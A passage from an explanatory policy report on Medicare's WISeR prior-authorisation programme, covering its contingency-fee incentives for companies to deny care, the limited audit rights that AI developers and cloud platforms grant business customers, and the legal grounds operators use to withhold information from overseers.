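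That figure is out of date because Medicare has since changed how it pays for skin substitutes. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reported that the change should cut spending on them by 90 per cent. If the average payment fell by that much, the fee would fall to about $514. CMS can also switch temporarily to a benchmark based only on claims made after a change in law or payment policy, so that companies do not earn a share of prices Medicare no longer pays.

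Skin substitutes accounted for 83 per cent of Medicare's 2024 spending on the services that WISeR covers, according to KFF. WISeR reviews them only in regions with a local coverage policy for them, so two companies that do equally good work could earn very different amounts.

For cheap services, the formula can discourage even correct refusals. At the same discount, the company earns $48.50 for refusing a service with a $200 benchmark, but half an hour of a clinician's time at $120 an hour costs $60. The company would lose money by refusing the request properly and would do better to let the software approve it. CMS was aware of the general problem when it chose the services, and wanted each one to cost more than a review.

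The discount only partly corrects for denials that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for the $4,000 service, and the old contractors would have denied 30 of them. If the company refuses 200, including those 30, it has prevented 170 treatments that Medicare would otherwise have paid for. A quarter of the savings is $170,000. But the formula takes 3 per cent off the fee for all 200 refusals instead of excluding the 30, so the company earns $194,000. A company that refused only the original 30 would save Medicare no additional money but still earn $29,100.

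There is also an error in the other direction. Some doctors may stop requesting a treatment because they expect a refusal or want to avoid the paperwork. Medicare then saves money, but the company earns nothing, because it earns a fee only when it refuses a request or a bill. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out which error is larger.

### Why some reports give a lower share

Before the launch, the American Hospital Association (AHA) wrote that CMS had indicated a share of 10 to 20 per cent. In March 2026, EFF put it at "as much as 20 percent". The current guide, dated 1 May 2026, gives 25 per cent for all services and regions.

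A likely explanation is the first amendment to CMS's agreements with the companies, which changed the payment method. According to the guide's version history, CMS revised the guide on 23 December 2025 to include those changes. The amendment may have raised the rate, but the history does not give the earlier one, and CMS promised only "a percentage" in its original request for applications.

### Which refusals earn a fee

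CMS pays a company for a refusal only if the doctor does not win approval by resubmitting the request within 120 days. If the patient has the treatment anyway and somebody successfully appeals the denied claim, the company loses the fee or has to return it. It also gets no fee for refusing a request from an exempt doctor or a treatment it has already approved for the same patient and doctor.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several features of the payment design as safeguards against wrong refusals. One is that a company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. The company also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS argues that this gives companies a reason to decide correctly the first time.

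According to the participant guide, however, a request made 120 days or more after the first decision counts as new for payment purposes, so a company that refuses a patient in January and again in June can earn two fees. One request can also earn two fees if it includes an add-on service, because CMS pays for add-ons separately. Since April, companies have been able to approve part of a request and refuse the rest, and the refused part can earn a fee.

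If nobody resubmits or appeals a refused request, the company also keeps its fee regardless of the reason. The doctor may have accepted that the treatment was unnecessary, or may have lacked the time to collect the missing records and send the request again. CMS states that companies are paid only when a request fails Medicare's coverage criteria. However, a company can also refuse a request because of technical errors, and the guide's payment conditions do not exclude such refusals if the request contains the basic data needed to calculate the fee. Companies earn nothing for requests they dismiss without a medical review.

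The fee can affect decisions about exemptions as well as refusals. A doctor who makes 100 requests a year and wins approval for 90 of them qualifies for an exemption. In the $4,000 example, the ten refusals could have earned the company up to $9,700. An exemption removes that income but also saves the company 100 reviews, so it costs the company money only if an average review costs less than $97. Companies may set the approval rate needed for an exemption below 90 per cent, but not above it. At 80 per cent, the company could give up as much as $19,400 on 100 requests, so it has less reason to lower the rate.

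### How much a low quality score costs

CMS calculates the quality score by dividing the points a company earned by the points available. A score of 85 to 100 per cent brings full payment, 60 to 84 per cent brings 95 per cent of it, and anything lower brings 90 per cent. CMS planned from the start to use the score to limit what it called "adverse incentives" in its request for applications. The planned measures included speed, the quality of the company's paperwork, the experience of doctors and patients, and audits of decisions.

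Even the lowest score leaves a company with nine-tenths of its pay. In the $4,000 example, 1,000 payable refusals earn $970,000 at full quality and $873,000 at the lowest. The company would need 112 more payable refusals, about 11 per cent, to make up the difference. If working less carefully added more than that, the company would earn more even with the lowest score.

The steps between the bands matter more than the average effect. A company that slips from 85 to 84 loses 5 per cent of its pay for the quarter, $48,500 in this example, so a company close to the line has good reason to be careful. A company that falls from 59 to 20 loses nothing further through the multiplier, and one that falls from 99 to 86 is not affected.

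Speed and accuracy also count toward the same total, so a company might make up for some wrong decisions by answering quickly, depending on how CMS weights the two.

### When a wrong refusal pays

A company deciding whether to refuse a request that meets Medicare's criteria would compare the expected fee with the costs. Let *F* be the fee if the refusal stands and *p* the chance that a resubmission or appeal reverses it. *C* is the extra cost of refusing instead of approving, including the clinician's time and any later reviews. *S* is the expected cost of sanctions, such as a lower quality score or the loss of the contract. The expected gain from the wrong refusal is then:

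**expected gain = (1 − *p*) × *F* − *C* − *S***

The chance of reversal depends on how often people contest refusals and how often they win. If doctors contest a quarter of wrong refusals and win 80 per cent of those challenges, the company loses its fee in only 20 per cent of cases. With a fee of $970 and extra costs of $100, its expected gain is $676 per wrong refusal before sanctions. Without sanctions, wrong refusals would remain profitable until about 90 per cent of them were reversed.

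These numbers are illustrative because the real ones are not public. Even a published reversal rate would not give *p*, because it would cover all refusals, and *p* is the chance that a wrong refusal is reversed. To estimate *p*, an auditor would have to find the wrong refusals in a random sample and trace what happened to each. In a June letter to CMS published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked how many refusals the companies had reversed after a doctor spoke to one of their reviewers, and when CMS would publish its first audit.

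Prior authorisation probably makes *p* lower than a review of the bill would. A doctor whose bill goes unpaid has already done the work and so has a reason to appeal. When a request is refused, the doctor has to treat the patient and risk not being paid before anyone can appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request without that risk, so resubmission is the more important safeguard, but only for doctors who have staff to do it.

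Taking fees back after an appeal is also a limited deterrent. The company returns the fee from the wrong refusal, but the payment formula adds no fine. If returning the fee were the only consequence, the company would lose only its review costs on the wrong refusals that were caught and would keep the fees from the rest.

CMS calculates the final payment at least 120 days after each quarter ends, when the time for resubmissions has run out, which helps it correct early errors. Under the original plan, it would have held a payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmitted the request. CMS can also pay half of a quarter's projected fees in advance, usually within two months. CMS deducts this advance from the final payment, but the advance doesn't depend on the quality score and may count refusals that doctors later overturn.

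The expected cost of sanctions, *S*, may be the largest deterrent. A company that loses its place in WISeR loses all future fees, and its reputation with private insurers may suffer too. CMS has at least looked for suspicious refusals. Hanson reported that in March 2026 it wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

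CMS also warned Innovaccer in February that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines for its online portal. The threat would have had little effect during any period when the company was approving every request automatically, because it had no fees to lose. When approvals earn nothing, withholding pay works best against a company that refuses many requests, so CMS would need another sanction for one that approves too many.

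CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which quoted records that EFF obtained. EFF's index of those records lists the actuary's estimates of the programme's impact.

The formula supports a narrower version of that warning. The companies gain from refusals that nobody reverses, as long as the fee exceeds their costs and the expected sanctions. They lose money on refusals that a doctor quickly overturns. The riskiest cases are therefore expensive treatments for patients whose doctors are unlikely to try again, and auditors should sample those most heavily.

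None of this shows that a WISeR company has refused requests in order to earn more. The high refusal rates in the first months could have other causes. Comparing similar requests with different fees would be more informative. If a company became stricter about a service when its benchmark rose, and the medical evidence had not changed, money would be a more likely explanation.

### Earlier contingency fees

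For many years, Medicare has used private recovery auditors, who look for improper payments among claims it has already paid and keep a percentage of what they recover. They too must give up the fee if the doctor or hospital wins on appeal.

That safeguard is likely to work better for recovery auditors than for WISeR. Recovery auditors review treatment the patient has already had, so a wrong decision does not leave anyone waiting in pain. The hospital stands to lose money it has already received, and it often has staff who handle such disputes. WISeR's reviews of unpaid bills are fairly similar, but its prior authorisation decisions are not, because many refusals will never lead to a claim.

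California is stricter about traffic cameras. Its Vehicle Code forbids local governments from paying a camera supplier per ticket or with a share of ticket revenue. A supplier on a flat monthly fee earns the same from an accurate camera as from one that photographs innocent drivers. The supplier can still save money by neglecting maintenance, but a city can check maintenance more easily than it can check whether thousands of tickets were justified.

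Under a similar rule for WISeR, CMS could pay the companies for each completed review and test a random sample of both approvals and refusals. CMS would lose the advantage of paying only for savings, and it would have to guard against automatic approvals, which would again earn a fee. In June, the House Appropriations Committee backed a much blunter remedy when it approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare, but the bill stalled, according to Hanson.

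### Who pays for an audit?

A right to audit is of little use if nobody has a reason to pay for the audit. When the customer pays, as OpenAI's terms require, it has to spend money before it knows whether anything is wrong, and a small customer may never do so. If the operator pays and also picks the auditor, audits are more likely to happen, but the auditor has a reason to please the operator. Assurance reports spread the cost over many customers, but they rarely address any one customer's cases.

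Checking the bill is the easiest audit to justify, because the customer gets back any overcharge it finds. CMS is well placed to do this in WISeR because it calculates the fees itself, and Medicare's own systems hold the claims and appeals that show whether a refusal still qualifies for a fee. CMS depends on the companies for some other data, including their records of requests and decisions. The companies can contest errors in the final calculation, so both sides have a reason to check the figures.

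An audit of the decisions can cost the customer more than the auditor's fee. In the $4,000 example, Medicare avoids a $4,000 payment and pays the company $970, so it saves $3,030. Suppose an audit finds that 100 such refusals were wrong and CMS reverses them. Medicare could recover $97,000 in fees but would have to pay $400,000 for the treatments. If the audit instead found 100 refusals that a company had billed twice, Medicare would recover the $97,000 and have no treatments to pay for.

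CMS officials do not keep the savings, and the agency has a duty to cover treatments that meet Medicare's criteria. Pressure from Congress and the risk of harm to patients also give it reasons to look for wrong refusals. But an overseer whose budget benefits from the operator's errors should not be the only one deciding whether to look for them. A private insurer that pays an operator a share of the savings has the same conflict, and its profits depend on the savings.

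The audit need not be expensive. A random sample of 400 refusals is enough to estimate what percentage were wrong, to within about five points. If an independent clinician charged $150 to reread each file, the sample would cost $60,000, roughly what a company earns from 62 payable refusals in the $4,000 example.

A contract could secure that money by setting aside a small part of every fee, so that the audit would not depend on a yearly budget decision. If the operator earned $970 for each of 10,000 refusals, 1 per cent of its fees would come to $97,000, enough to reread more than 600 files. The operator should not choose the auditor or the files, and the sample should include uncontested refusals, because those are the ones for which the operator keeps its fee.

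## What audit rights do AI developers and hosting platforms give their business customers?

An operator and its customer can negotiate audit terms. The operator usually has less room to negotiate with the developer or hosting platform that supplies its model, because these companies sell to most businesses on standard terms. Those terms limit what the operator can find out about the model, and therefore what access it can give its customer.

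The audit rights in the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and Google cover how the supplier handles and protects data. None of the five gives a customer the right to inspect how the developer trained a model, what its safety tests found or what changed between versions.

### The five audit clauses

The right to audit is in a data processing addendum, a contract attachment that sets the rules for handling personal data. The right exists largely because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that process personal data for others to allow audits.

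OpenAI's addendum (2025), which took effect in January 2026, allows an audit only to the extent that data protection law requires one, so a customer may have no right to inspect anything if no such law applies. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* has a similar condition. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), any business customer can request an audit in writing, whether or not a law requires one.

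Under the April 2025 version of its addendum, Microsoft hires independent auditors at least once a year and gives customers their reports, which it expects to be enough for most customers (Microsoft, 2025). A customer can have a separate audit only if those reports and Microsoft's other documents cannot reasonably meet the customer's audit requirements under data protection law.

AWS gives its customers the least control. Under the terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run from within the EU, customers exercise their audit right by instructing AWS to carry out the yearly security audit it already commissions (AWS, 2025). A customer can ask for a different audit and can end the contract if AWS declines. The same clause appears in older copies of AWS's general addendum on Law Insider, a contract database.

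| Supplier | When a customer may audit | How often | Who audits | Who pays | Can a report replace the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When data protection law requires it | Once a year | The customer or someone acting for it | The customer | Yes, a summary can, where the law permits |
| Anthropic | On written request | Once in 12 months, or sooner after signs of non-compliance or if a regulator requires it | The customer or an auditor it chooses | The customer | No, the customer can have both |
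| Google | When privacy law requires it | No stated limit | The customer or an independent auditor, whom Google may reject | The customer, and Google may charge for its own costs | Only if the customer chooses |
| Microsoft | When reports do not meet the customer's legal requirements | No stated limit | An independent, accredited firm | The customer, including for Microsoft's time | Yes, if it meets those requirements |
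| AWS (European Sovereign Cloud) | By instructing AWS to run its own audit | At least once a year | Auditors AWS chooses | AWS | In effect, yes |

None of the five suppliers sets a fixed number of days' notice for an audit. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft require the customer to agree the date and scope with them first, which could let a reluctant supplier delay an audit for months. Only Microsoft's terms bar it from using this requirement to delay the audit unreasonably.

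Customers may also have to pay for the supplier's time on top of the auditor's fee. If an audit takes ten days of Microsoft's staff time at an illustrative $2,000 a day, that adds $20,000 to the customer's bill. Anthropic also charges for its own costs, unless data protection law requires the audit or the audit follows a security breach. AWS's audit is free to the customer, but AWS picks the auditors, and they check against a general security standard instead of investigating the customer's questions.

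Google can reject an auditor that it reasonably considers unqualified, not independent, a competitor or otherwise clearly unsuitable. The customer can then appoint another or do the audit itself. This is a sensible protection of valuable secrets, but the best-qualified experts on large AI models may well have worked for one of Google's competitors.

The terms also restrict what a customer can do with its audit findings. Anthropic lets a customer use them only to meet the customer's own regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic complies with the addendum. OpenAI treats the results as its own confidential information. A hospital that discovered a serious problem could not freely warn other hospitals that use the same model.

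If a customer's audit of Microsoft finds a material failure to comply, the customer must share the report with Microsoft, which must promptly correct the failure. The other four audit clauses don't require the company to correct failures, so its customers would have to rely on the rest of the contract to get a problem fixed.

### What an audit would reveal about the model

OpenAI limits an inspection to what is necessary to confirm that it processes customer data as agreed, and it defines customer data as personal data it processes for the customer. For example, an auditor could ask who had access to patients' records, which subcontractors received them and whether OpenAI deleted them on time.

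The auditor could probably also ask whether the customer's records had ended up in a model's training data. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' content, although OpenAI's customers can agree to it. The audit clauses go no further into training, so they would not let the auditor find out what other data the developer had used.

Suppose an insurer suspects that a model recommends refusal more often for patients over 80 than for younger patients with the same condition. The developer could pass the audit by storing, protecting and deleting every record as agreed, even if the insurer's suspicion is correct.

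The main contracts leave customers to evaluate the output themselves. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes them "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and suitable for their purpose. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers the same task and disclaim any promise that the output is accurate.

Customers can do some of this work without an audit clause, because anyone with an account can send the model test cases and examine its answers. This is black-box access, which covers inputs and outputs but not the model's internals. The insurer could submit the same invented medical history hundreds of times, changing only the patient's age, and compare the recommendations.

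AWS (2026) explicitly allows customers to benchmark its services if they give AWS everything it would need to repeat the test. An insurer that tested the system on real patients' files might have to give those files to AWS, so invented patient files are safer for this reason too.

OpenAI and Anthropic limit this kind of testing. Both forbid customers from reverse engineering their services, and OpenAI also forbids them from bypassing its safeguards. Checking whether a model treats older patients fairly is unlikely to break these rules, but testing whether prompts can get past its safeguards might, so a careful tester would get written permission first.

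An ordinary account is therefore more useful than the audit clause for checking a model's behaviour. But in many arrangements the operator has the account, and its customer can run tests only if the operator agrees.

#### Version changes

A test of an AI system is valid only for the version tested. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires it to notify customers of any update that "materially reduces" what the service can do. Customers then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract.

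A change in a model's judgement may not count as a reduction in functionality. If an update raised the share of requests that the model recommends refusing from 5 to 8 per cent, an operator with 10,000 requests a month would get 300 more recommendations to refuse each month. The service would still do everything it did before, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to tell anyone.

Developers usually announce new models. These announcements are helpful, but the audit clauses give customers no right to inspect the evidence for a release, such as the test results the developer relied on when deciding to release the new version.

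OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation describes how a model should behave, a customer could complain that the model behaves differently, but would need its own tests to prove it.

#### What a SOC 2 report adds

All five companies offer reports by outside auditors. In an earlier contract, Google (2018) defined a SOC 2 report as a confidential report on its systems that examines logical and physical security controls. Logical controls include passwords and permissions, and physical ones include locks and guards. OpenAI says its reports evaluate the design and effectiveness of its security policies, procedures and controls.

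A customer can learn from such a report whether former employees lost their access on time, or whether somebody approved software changes before they went live. An auditor can check this much more thoroughly than a customer could from outside.

The SOC 2 framework has an optional category, processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. An operator could ask its auditor to include it, but the auditor would compare the system with the operator's own commitments. An operator that had never promised a particular error rate could therefore pass without measuring one.

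Customers also need to check that the report covers the service they use. Google publishes a list of the services each report covers. OpenAI warns that its beta services have not gone through the same auditing as its other services, so an operator that builds on a beta feature may be showing its customers a report that does not cover that feature.

### The same model with different audit rights

A business that uses Anthropic's Claude models has different audit rights depending on how it buys access. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* says that when customers use Claude through another company's platform, that platform's terms govern their use, but the contracts are more complicated than this.

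Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, AWS's hosting platform, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Customers who buy them accept Anthropic's commercial terms, which include its addendum and the audit clause in it. But AWS itself sells the Qwen models developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Alibaba gives buyers only a software licence. An operator that switched from Anthropic's Claude to Qwen on Bedrock would therefore lose its right to audit the developer.

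The right to audit Anthropic is less useful on Bedrock than it appears, because Anthropic normally cannot see customers' prompts there. An auditor who visited Anthropic would therefore not normally find the operator's prompts.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* include an exception for "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs Anthropic may keep and review for safety. Such an exception would explain why users of Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock at first had to share their prompts with Anthropic.

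Anthropic itself operates Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, and its own terms cover the prompts and outputs. Microsoft's addendum covers related data, such as identity, billing and usage records, according to an answer on Microsoft's support site. In this arrangement, the company that grants the audit right also holds the records. But Microsoft explains that customers can choose to have Anthropic keep no prompts or outputs after answering, which leaves none to inspect.

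Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also uses Claude. Anthropic is Microsoft's subcontractor for that product, and Microsoft applies its own addendum. Customers could previously use Anthropic's models there under Anthropic's terms, but Microsoft has withdrawn that option.

Copilot customers may have gained from the change. In the April 2025 addendum, Microsoft promises auditors access to the relevant systems, premises and documents of both Microsoft and its subcontractors. In principle, a customer with no Anthropic contract could therefore send an auditor to Anthropic, but it would first have to establish that Microsoft's reports were not enough.

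Microsoft's audit commitments have exceptions. For example, its data-management tool Purview can scan data that a customer keeps in other companies' clouds, but the audit commitments for that feature do not cover those companies' computers.

#### When a new company joins the chain

Customers can only ask about subcontractors they know of, and suppliers can add new ones during a contract. Microsoft used to give at least six months' notice before a new subcontractor could access customer data. On 22 May 2026, it cut the notice period to 30 days for subcontractors that support AI functions, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers can switch off a new AI subcontractor until at least six months after the notice.

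A customer that still objects can cancel without penalty, but it may have to give up all of Microsoft 365, including its email. Few organisations would do that because of one subcontractor. A reasonable argument for the shorter notice is that companies replace AI models and safety tools much faster than ordinary software. Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, concludes that reviewing suppliers once a year is no longer enough.

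Anthropic gives customers 15 days to object to a new subcontractor, and OpenAI gives them 30. Both companies hold their subcontractors to data protection duties similar to their own and accept liability for what those subcontractors do. However, a customer's right to inspect does not automatically extend to subcontractors.

### Where the right to inspect stops

In the earlier example of the health insurer whose operator screens requests for spinal surgery, suppose the operator runs Claude on Bedrock. A patient complains about a refusal, and the insurer wants to know whether the software misread the clinic's notes.

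1. **From the insurer to the operator.** The insurer has whatever rights it negotiated. With a good contract, it can get the full prompt, the model's draft finding, the version number and the reviewer's notes.
2. **From the operator to AWS.** The operator can retrieve its own model calls if it switched on the log, and needs no audit right to do so. If it wants to inspect AWS's systems, it will probably have to accept the security audit that AWS commissions.
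3. **From the operator to Anthropic.** The operator can audit how Anthropic handles personal data, usually once a year and at its own expense. Anthropic normally has no copy of the prompt, and the audit clause does not cover why the model misread it.
4. **From the insurer to AWS or Anthropic.** The insurer has no contract with either company, so it has no contractual right to inspect them.

The insurer therefore has no right of its own to inspect any company beyond the operator, though it may be able to get a little further with the operator's help. Under its European Sovereign Cloud terms, AWS lets a customer that handles another organisation's data request an audit on that organisation's behalf, but this is still only AWS's own security audit. If the operator used Google's cloud instead, it could ask Google to show its SOC reports to the insurer.

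Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports are harder to pass on. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a business may share confidential information only with its employees, agents and advisers who need it. OpenAI's terms are similar but also allow sharing with affiliates and contractors. An insurer is the operator's customer and probably fits none of these categories, so the operator would need the developer's permission to forward a SOC 2 report. The insurer could also ask the developer directly for the report.

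The insurer should therefore concentrate on its contract with the operator. It would be especially useful for the contract to provide a complete log of each case and permission to run invented cases through the operator's system. The log would show whether the clinic's notes reached the model in full, and the invented cases would show how often the whole system misreads similar notes, including errors caused by the operator's instructions. Neither term requires inspecting AWS or Anthropic.

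Under these terms, the insurer would need the developer's cooperation to find out why the model made a mistake, and the standard terms do not promise that cooperation. Without it, the insurer could still overturn the refusal, require the operator to change its instructions or model, and search for other patients affected by the same problem.

Recovering money would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI both generally cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the operator had paid $60,000 in that period for a model that contributed to $2 million of wrong refusals, it could usually recover no more than $60,000 from the developer. It would then have little financial reason to spend $100,000 auditing the developer, even if the insurer would benefit from the results.

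### What OpenAI requires of its own suppliers

Developers also buy services from other companies, and they ask for much more access than they grant. Some of OpenAI's subcontractors provide professional services for its customers and may work inside those customers' systems. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) set out what these subcontractors must do:

- Give OpenAI a list of everyone who will work on the project or have access to confidential data at least 15 days before the work starts, and update it within 24 hours of any change.
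- Keep security logs for at least a year, link sensitive actions to a named person or approved account, and give OpenAI the relevant logs on request.
- Test changes to code or settings before they go live, and keep the evidence for at least a year.
- Let OpenAI or its auditor review documents and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards.

A customer would find many of these records useful. If a system behaved differently after an update, the staffing list and logs could help show who changed what. But the subcontractor owes these records to OpenAI, so the customer has to get them from OpenAI.

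A subcontractor must tell OpenAI about a security incident within 24 hours, but it must not tell the customer unless OpenAI instructs it to or the law requires it. This gives customers one consistent account, but it also means that the engineers who discovered the problem in the customer's system may not be allowed to mention it. In its addendum, OpenAI promises to report personal data breaches to customers "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of hours. Anthropic promises to report security breaches within 48 hours.

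OpenAI's subcontractors must get a customer's written approval before moving customer data out of the customer's systems, and they must follow any customer policies that bind OpenAI. When negotiating with OpenAI, a customer could use these terms to ask for the staffing list, the relevant logs and a fixed deadline for incident reports. The subcontractors already have to produce the list and the logs, so providing copies should take little extra work.

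The difference is clearest in the rules for personal data. The terms that OpenAI (2023) sets for its suppliers can be compared directly with those it offers its customers:

| Term | OpenAI auditing a supplier | A customer auditing OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A legal requirement, a regulator's request or a reasonable belief that the supplier has broken the agreement | A requirement in data protection law |
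| Frequency | No stated limit | Once a year |
| Notice | 10 business days, or less in urgent cases | No fixed period |
| Cost | The supplier helps at no extra cost to OpenAI | The customer pays for everything |
| Report instead of an inspection | No such option for the supplier | OpenAI may offer a summary where the law permits |
| Objecting to a new subcontractor | For any reason | Within 30 days, with alternatives if OpenAI considers them commercially feasible |

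After a data breach, an OpenAI supplier must also investigate the cause, give OpenAI a written report and correct the problems it finds. OpenAI's customers get notice of a breach and reasonable assistance, but the addendum does not promise them an audit report on the cause.

OpenAI has some good reasons to treat suppliers and customers differently. It probably has far fewer suppliers than customers, so it can give each supplier closer attention, and it needs to check its suppliers to keep its promises to customers. Still, the supplier terms show that OpenAI considers it reasonable to ask for an audit after a suspected breach without paying the supplier for its help. A large customer could ask OpenAI for the same terms, and government agencies often negotiate their own.

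Even the stronger audit rights that OpenAI has over its own suppliers concern data and security. Its supplier terms for personal data would let it find out whether a contractor had mishandled a file, but not test the quality of the contractor's work.

Developers and hosting platforms can also demand information from their customers. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with its usage policy. AWS can ask for material related to a customer's content, including copies of the customer's own applications, to verify that the customer is following the agreement. Neither clause limits these requests to one a year or requires the supplier to pay the cost of answering them. Suppliers need some power of this kind to detect misuse, but a customer may have to reveal more about its system to AWS than AWS would reveal in return.

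### The case for limits, and shared audits

Suppliers have three main arguments for restricting inspections. A cloud company stores many customers' data on the same machines, so an auditor looking into one customer's records might see another's. Every visitor with access to sensitive systems is also a possible security risk. And inspections take staff away from running the service.

Audits could be extremely expensive if every customer used its rights. If a supplier had 10,000 business customers and each sent an auditor for two days a year, it would host 20,000 days of inspections, or about 80 auditors every working day. Most would ask the same questions about the same buildings. One thorough report shared by all customers is clearly better, and it gives small customers the work of a more skilled auditor than they could afford alone.

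These arguments justify limits on visits to data centres, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold information about the model. A notice that a new version refuses more borderline requests would expose no customer's data, and the developer could send the same notice to everyone. The same is true of test results, as long as the developer withholds details that would help attackers. Developers therefore need a different reason for not giving customers a right to this information. They may want to protect trade secrets, or avoid making promises about behaviour they cannot fully predict.

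In a pooled audit, several customers hire one auditor and share the cost and the results. European financial rules already allow banks to audit their technology suppliers this way. If 50 health insurers shared a $500,000 audit, each would pay $10,000, and the supplier would host one inspection instead of 50. The insurers would also choose the auditor and the questions, which they cannot do with a SOC 2 report.

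The standard terms make it difficult but not impossible for insurers to pool their audits. Anthropic's customers can appoint an outside auditor, so 50 of them could appoint the same firm. Each would still have to agree the scope with Anthropic, and could use the results only for its own compliance. OpenAI's customers would need permission to share their findings, because the results are OpenAI's confidential information. Customers of AWS's European Sovereign Cloud would have to persuade AWS to accept an auditor it had not chosen. A pool would therefore need a separate agreement with the supplier, but 50 insurers together have a better chance of getting one than any of them alone.

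A pool of customers could write a shared set of several thousand invented cases, run them on every new version of the model, and tell its members whenever the results changed. The pool would learn little about how the model behaves if it only repeated the standard data protection audit. Running the shared cases would not require access to anyone's premises, and if the members already had accounts, they could start without waiting for the supplier to agree to an audit.

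Shared tests of the model would still miss mistakes in each operator's own instructions. So each insurer would also have to run the shared cases through its own operator's system, which it can do only if its contract with the operator allows it.

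## What can an operator keep from the people overseeing it?

An insurer's operator may refuse to let it run invented cases through the system or read the instructions behind a decision. The operator may call the instructions a trade secret, cite its lawyers' advice, or say that only the model's developer knows the answer. The insurer needs to know which reason applies, because the remedies differ. For example, a court can order a company to hand over a secret document, but it can't recover a log that nobody kept.

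| Reason for withholding | Typical items | Who may be shut out | Who may still get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret or confidentiality clause | Source code, prompts, approval thresholds, fees | Customers, patients and the public | A court or regulator, often under conditions |
| Exemption in public-records law | Companies' applications, prices, an agency's internal advice | The public, including journalists and rival companies | The agency that holds them, and sometimes a court |
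| Legal privilege | Lawyers' advice, tests that lawyers commission for a lawsuit | Nearly everyone, including courts | Anyone the company chooses to tell |
| Security | Passwords, network plans, rules for detecting fraud | The public and most customers | A regulator or an approved auditor |
| No record exists | Deleted logs, error rates that nobody measured | Everyone | Nobody |
| Only the developer has it | Training data, changes between model versions, safety test results | The operator and its customers | A court or regulator with power over the developer |

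A customer's right to information comes mainly from its contract, and a regulator's from legislation. A court can compel the parties to a lawsuit to produce documents, but only those relevant to the claims. Freedom of information laws let the public request records from public bodies, but usually not from a private insurer or its operator. Suppose the operator's software approves every request that scores above 80. The operator might tell the insurer about this threshold in confidence, and a regulator might demand it, but a patient who scored 79 has no right to learn that it exists.

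### The usual grounds for refusing

The law protects a trade secret only as long as its owner keeps it secret. An operator that shows its prompts to an auditor under a duty of confidence keeps that protection, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse every inspection. Confidentiality clauses can cover much more than trade secrets, including an error rate that would be useless to a competitor.

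A confidentiality clause does not override public-records law. The Texas Attorney General has ruled that a public body must release information unless an exemption applies, whatever it promised the supplier. The trade-secret exemption applies only if there is specific factual evidence that the information is a trade secret. In a case about Blackboard, which sells software to schools, the Attorney General found no such evidence for some of the material the company wanted to protect under a related exemption, so the school district could not use that exemption to withhold it.

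American federal law gives companies more protection. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of privacy. The company does not have to prove that release would seriously harm its business. Other FOIA exemptions protect patients' medical details and an agency's internal discussions before a decision.

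Legal privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An operator that knows its software misreads 8 per cent of files cannot make that figure privileged by emailing it to a lawyer. If the lawyers commission the test because they expect a lawsuit, the results may get some protection. A customer can reduce this risk by requiring regular accuracy tests in the contract, so that the results are ordinary business records.

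Security is a good reason to withhold passwords and network plans. It can also justify keeping some decision rules private, because people may exploit them. If clinics learned that software approved any file mentioning six weeks of physiotherapy, some would add the phrase. This argument is weaker for WISeR, because Medicare's coverage rules are public and doctors already know what a good request should contain. It could become stronger, since the planning document EFF obtained lists medications without publicly available coverage criteria as possible additions.

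Even elected lawmakers can be shut out. Minnesota hired Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, to audit its Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Optum flagged more than $52.3 million that the state could recover, but large parts of the public version of its report were blacked out. The state's House of Representatives passed a bill to give lawmakers the full text, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines*.

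Missing records are harder to deal with than secret ones. An American company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but until then it can usually delete routine logs. If patients have 120 days to appeal and the operator deletes its logs after 30, the evidence can disappear three months before the deadline. FOIA does not help, because it does not require an agency to create a record it never had.

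An operator that rents a model may also be telling the truth when it says it does not know how the developer trained or changed it. The customer can still hold the operator responsible for using a system it cannot explain.

### Three court cases about secret formulas

#### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and did not contest a charge of driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The judge considered the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

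Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, claimed trade secret protection for how the software weighs its factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check how the software had reached its scores. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument.

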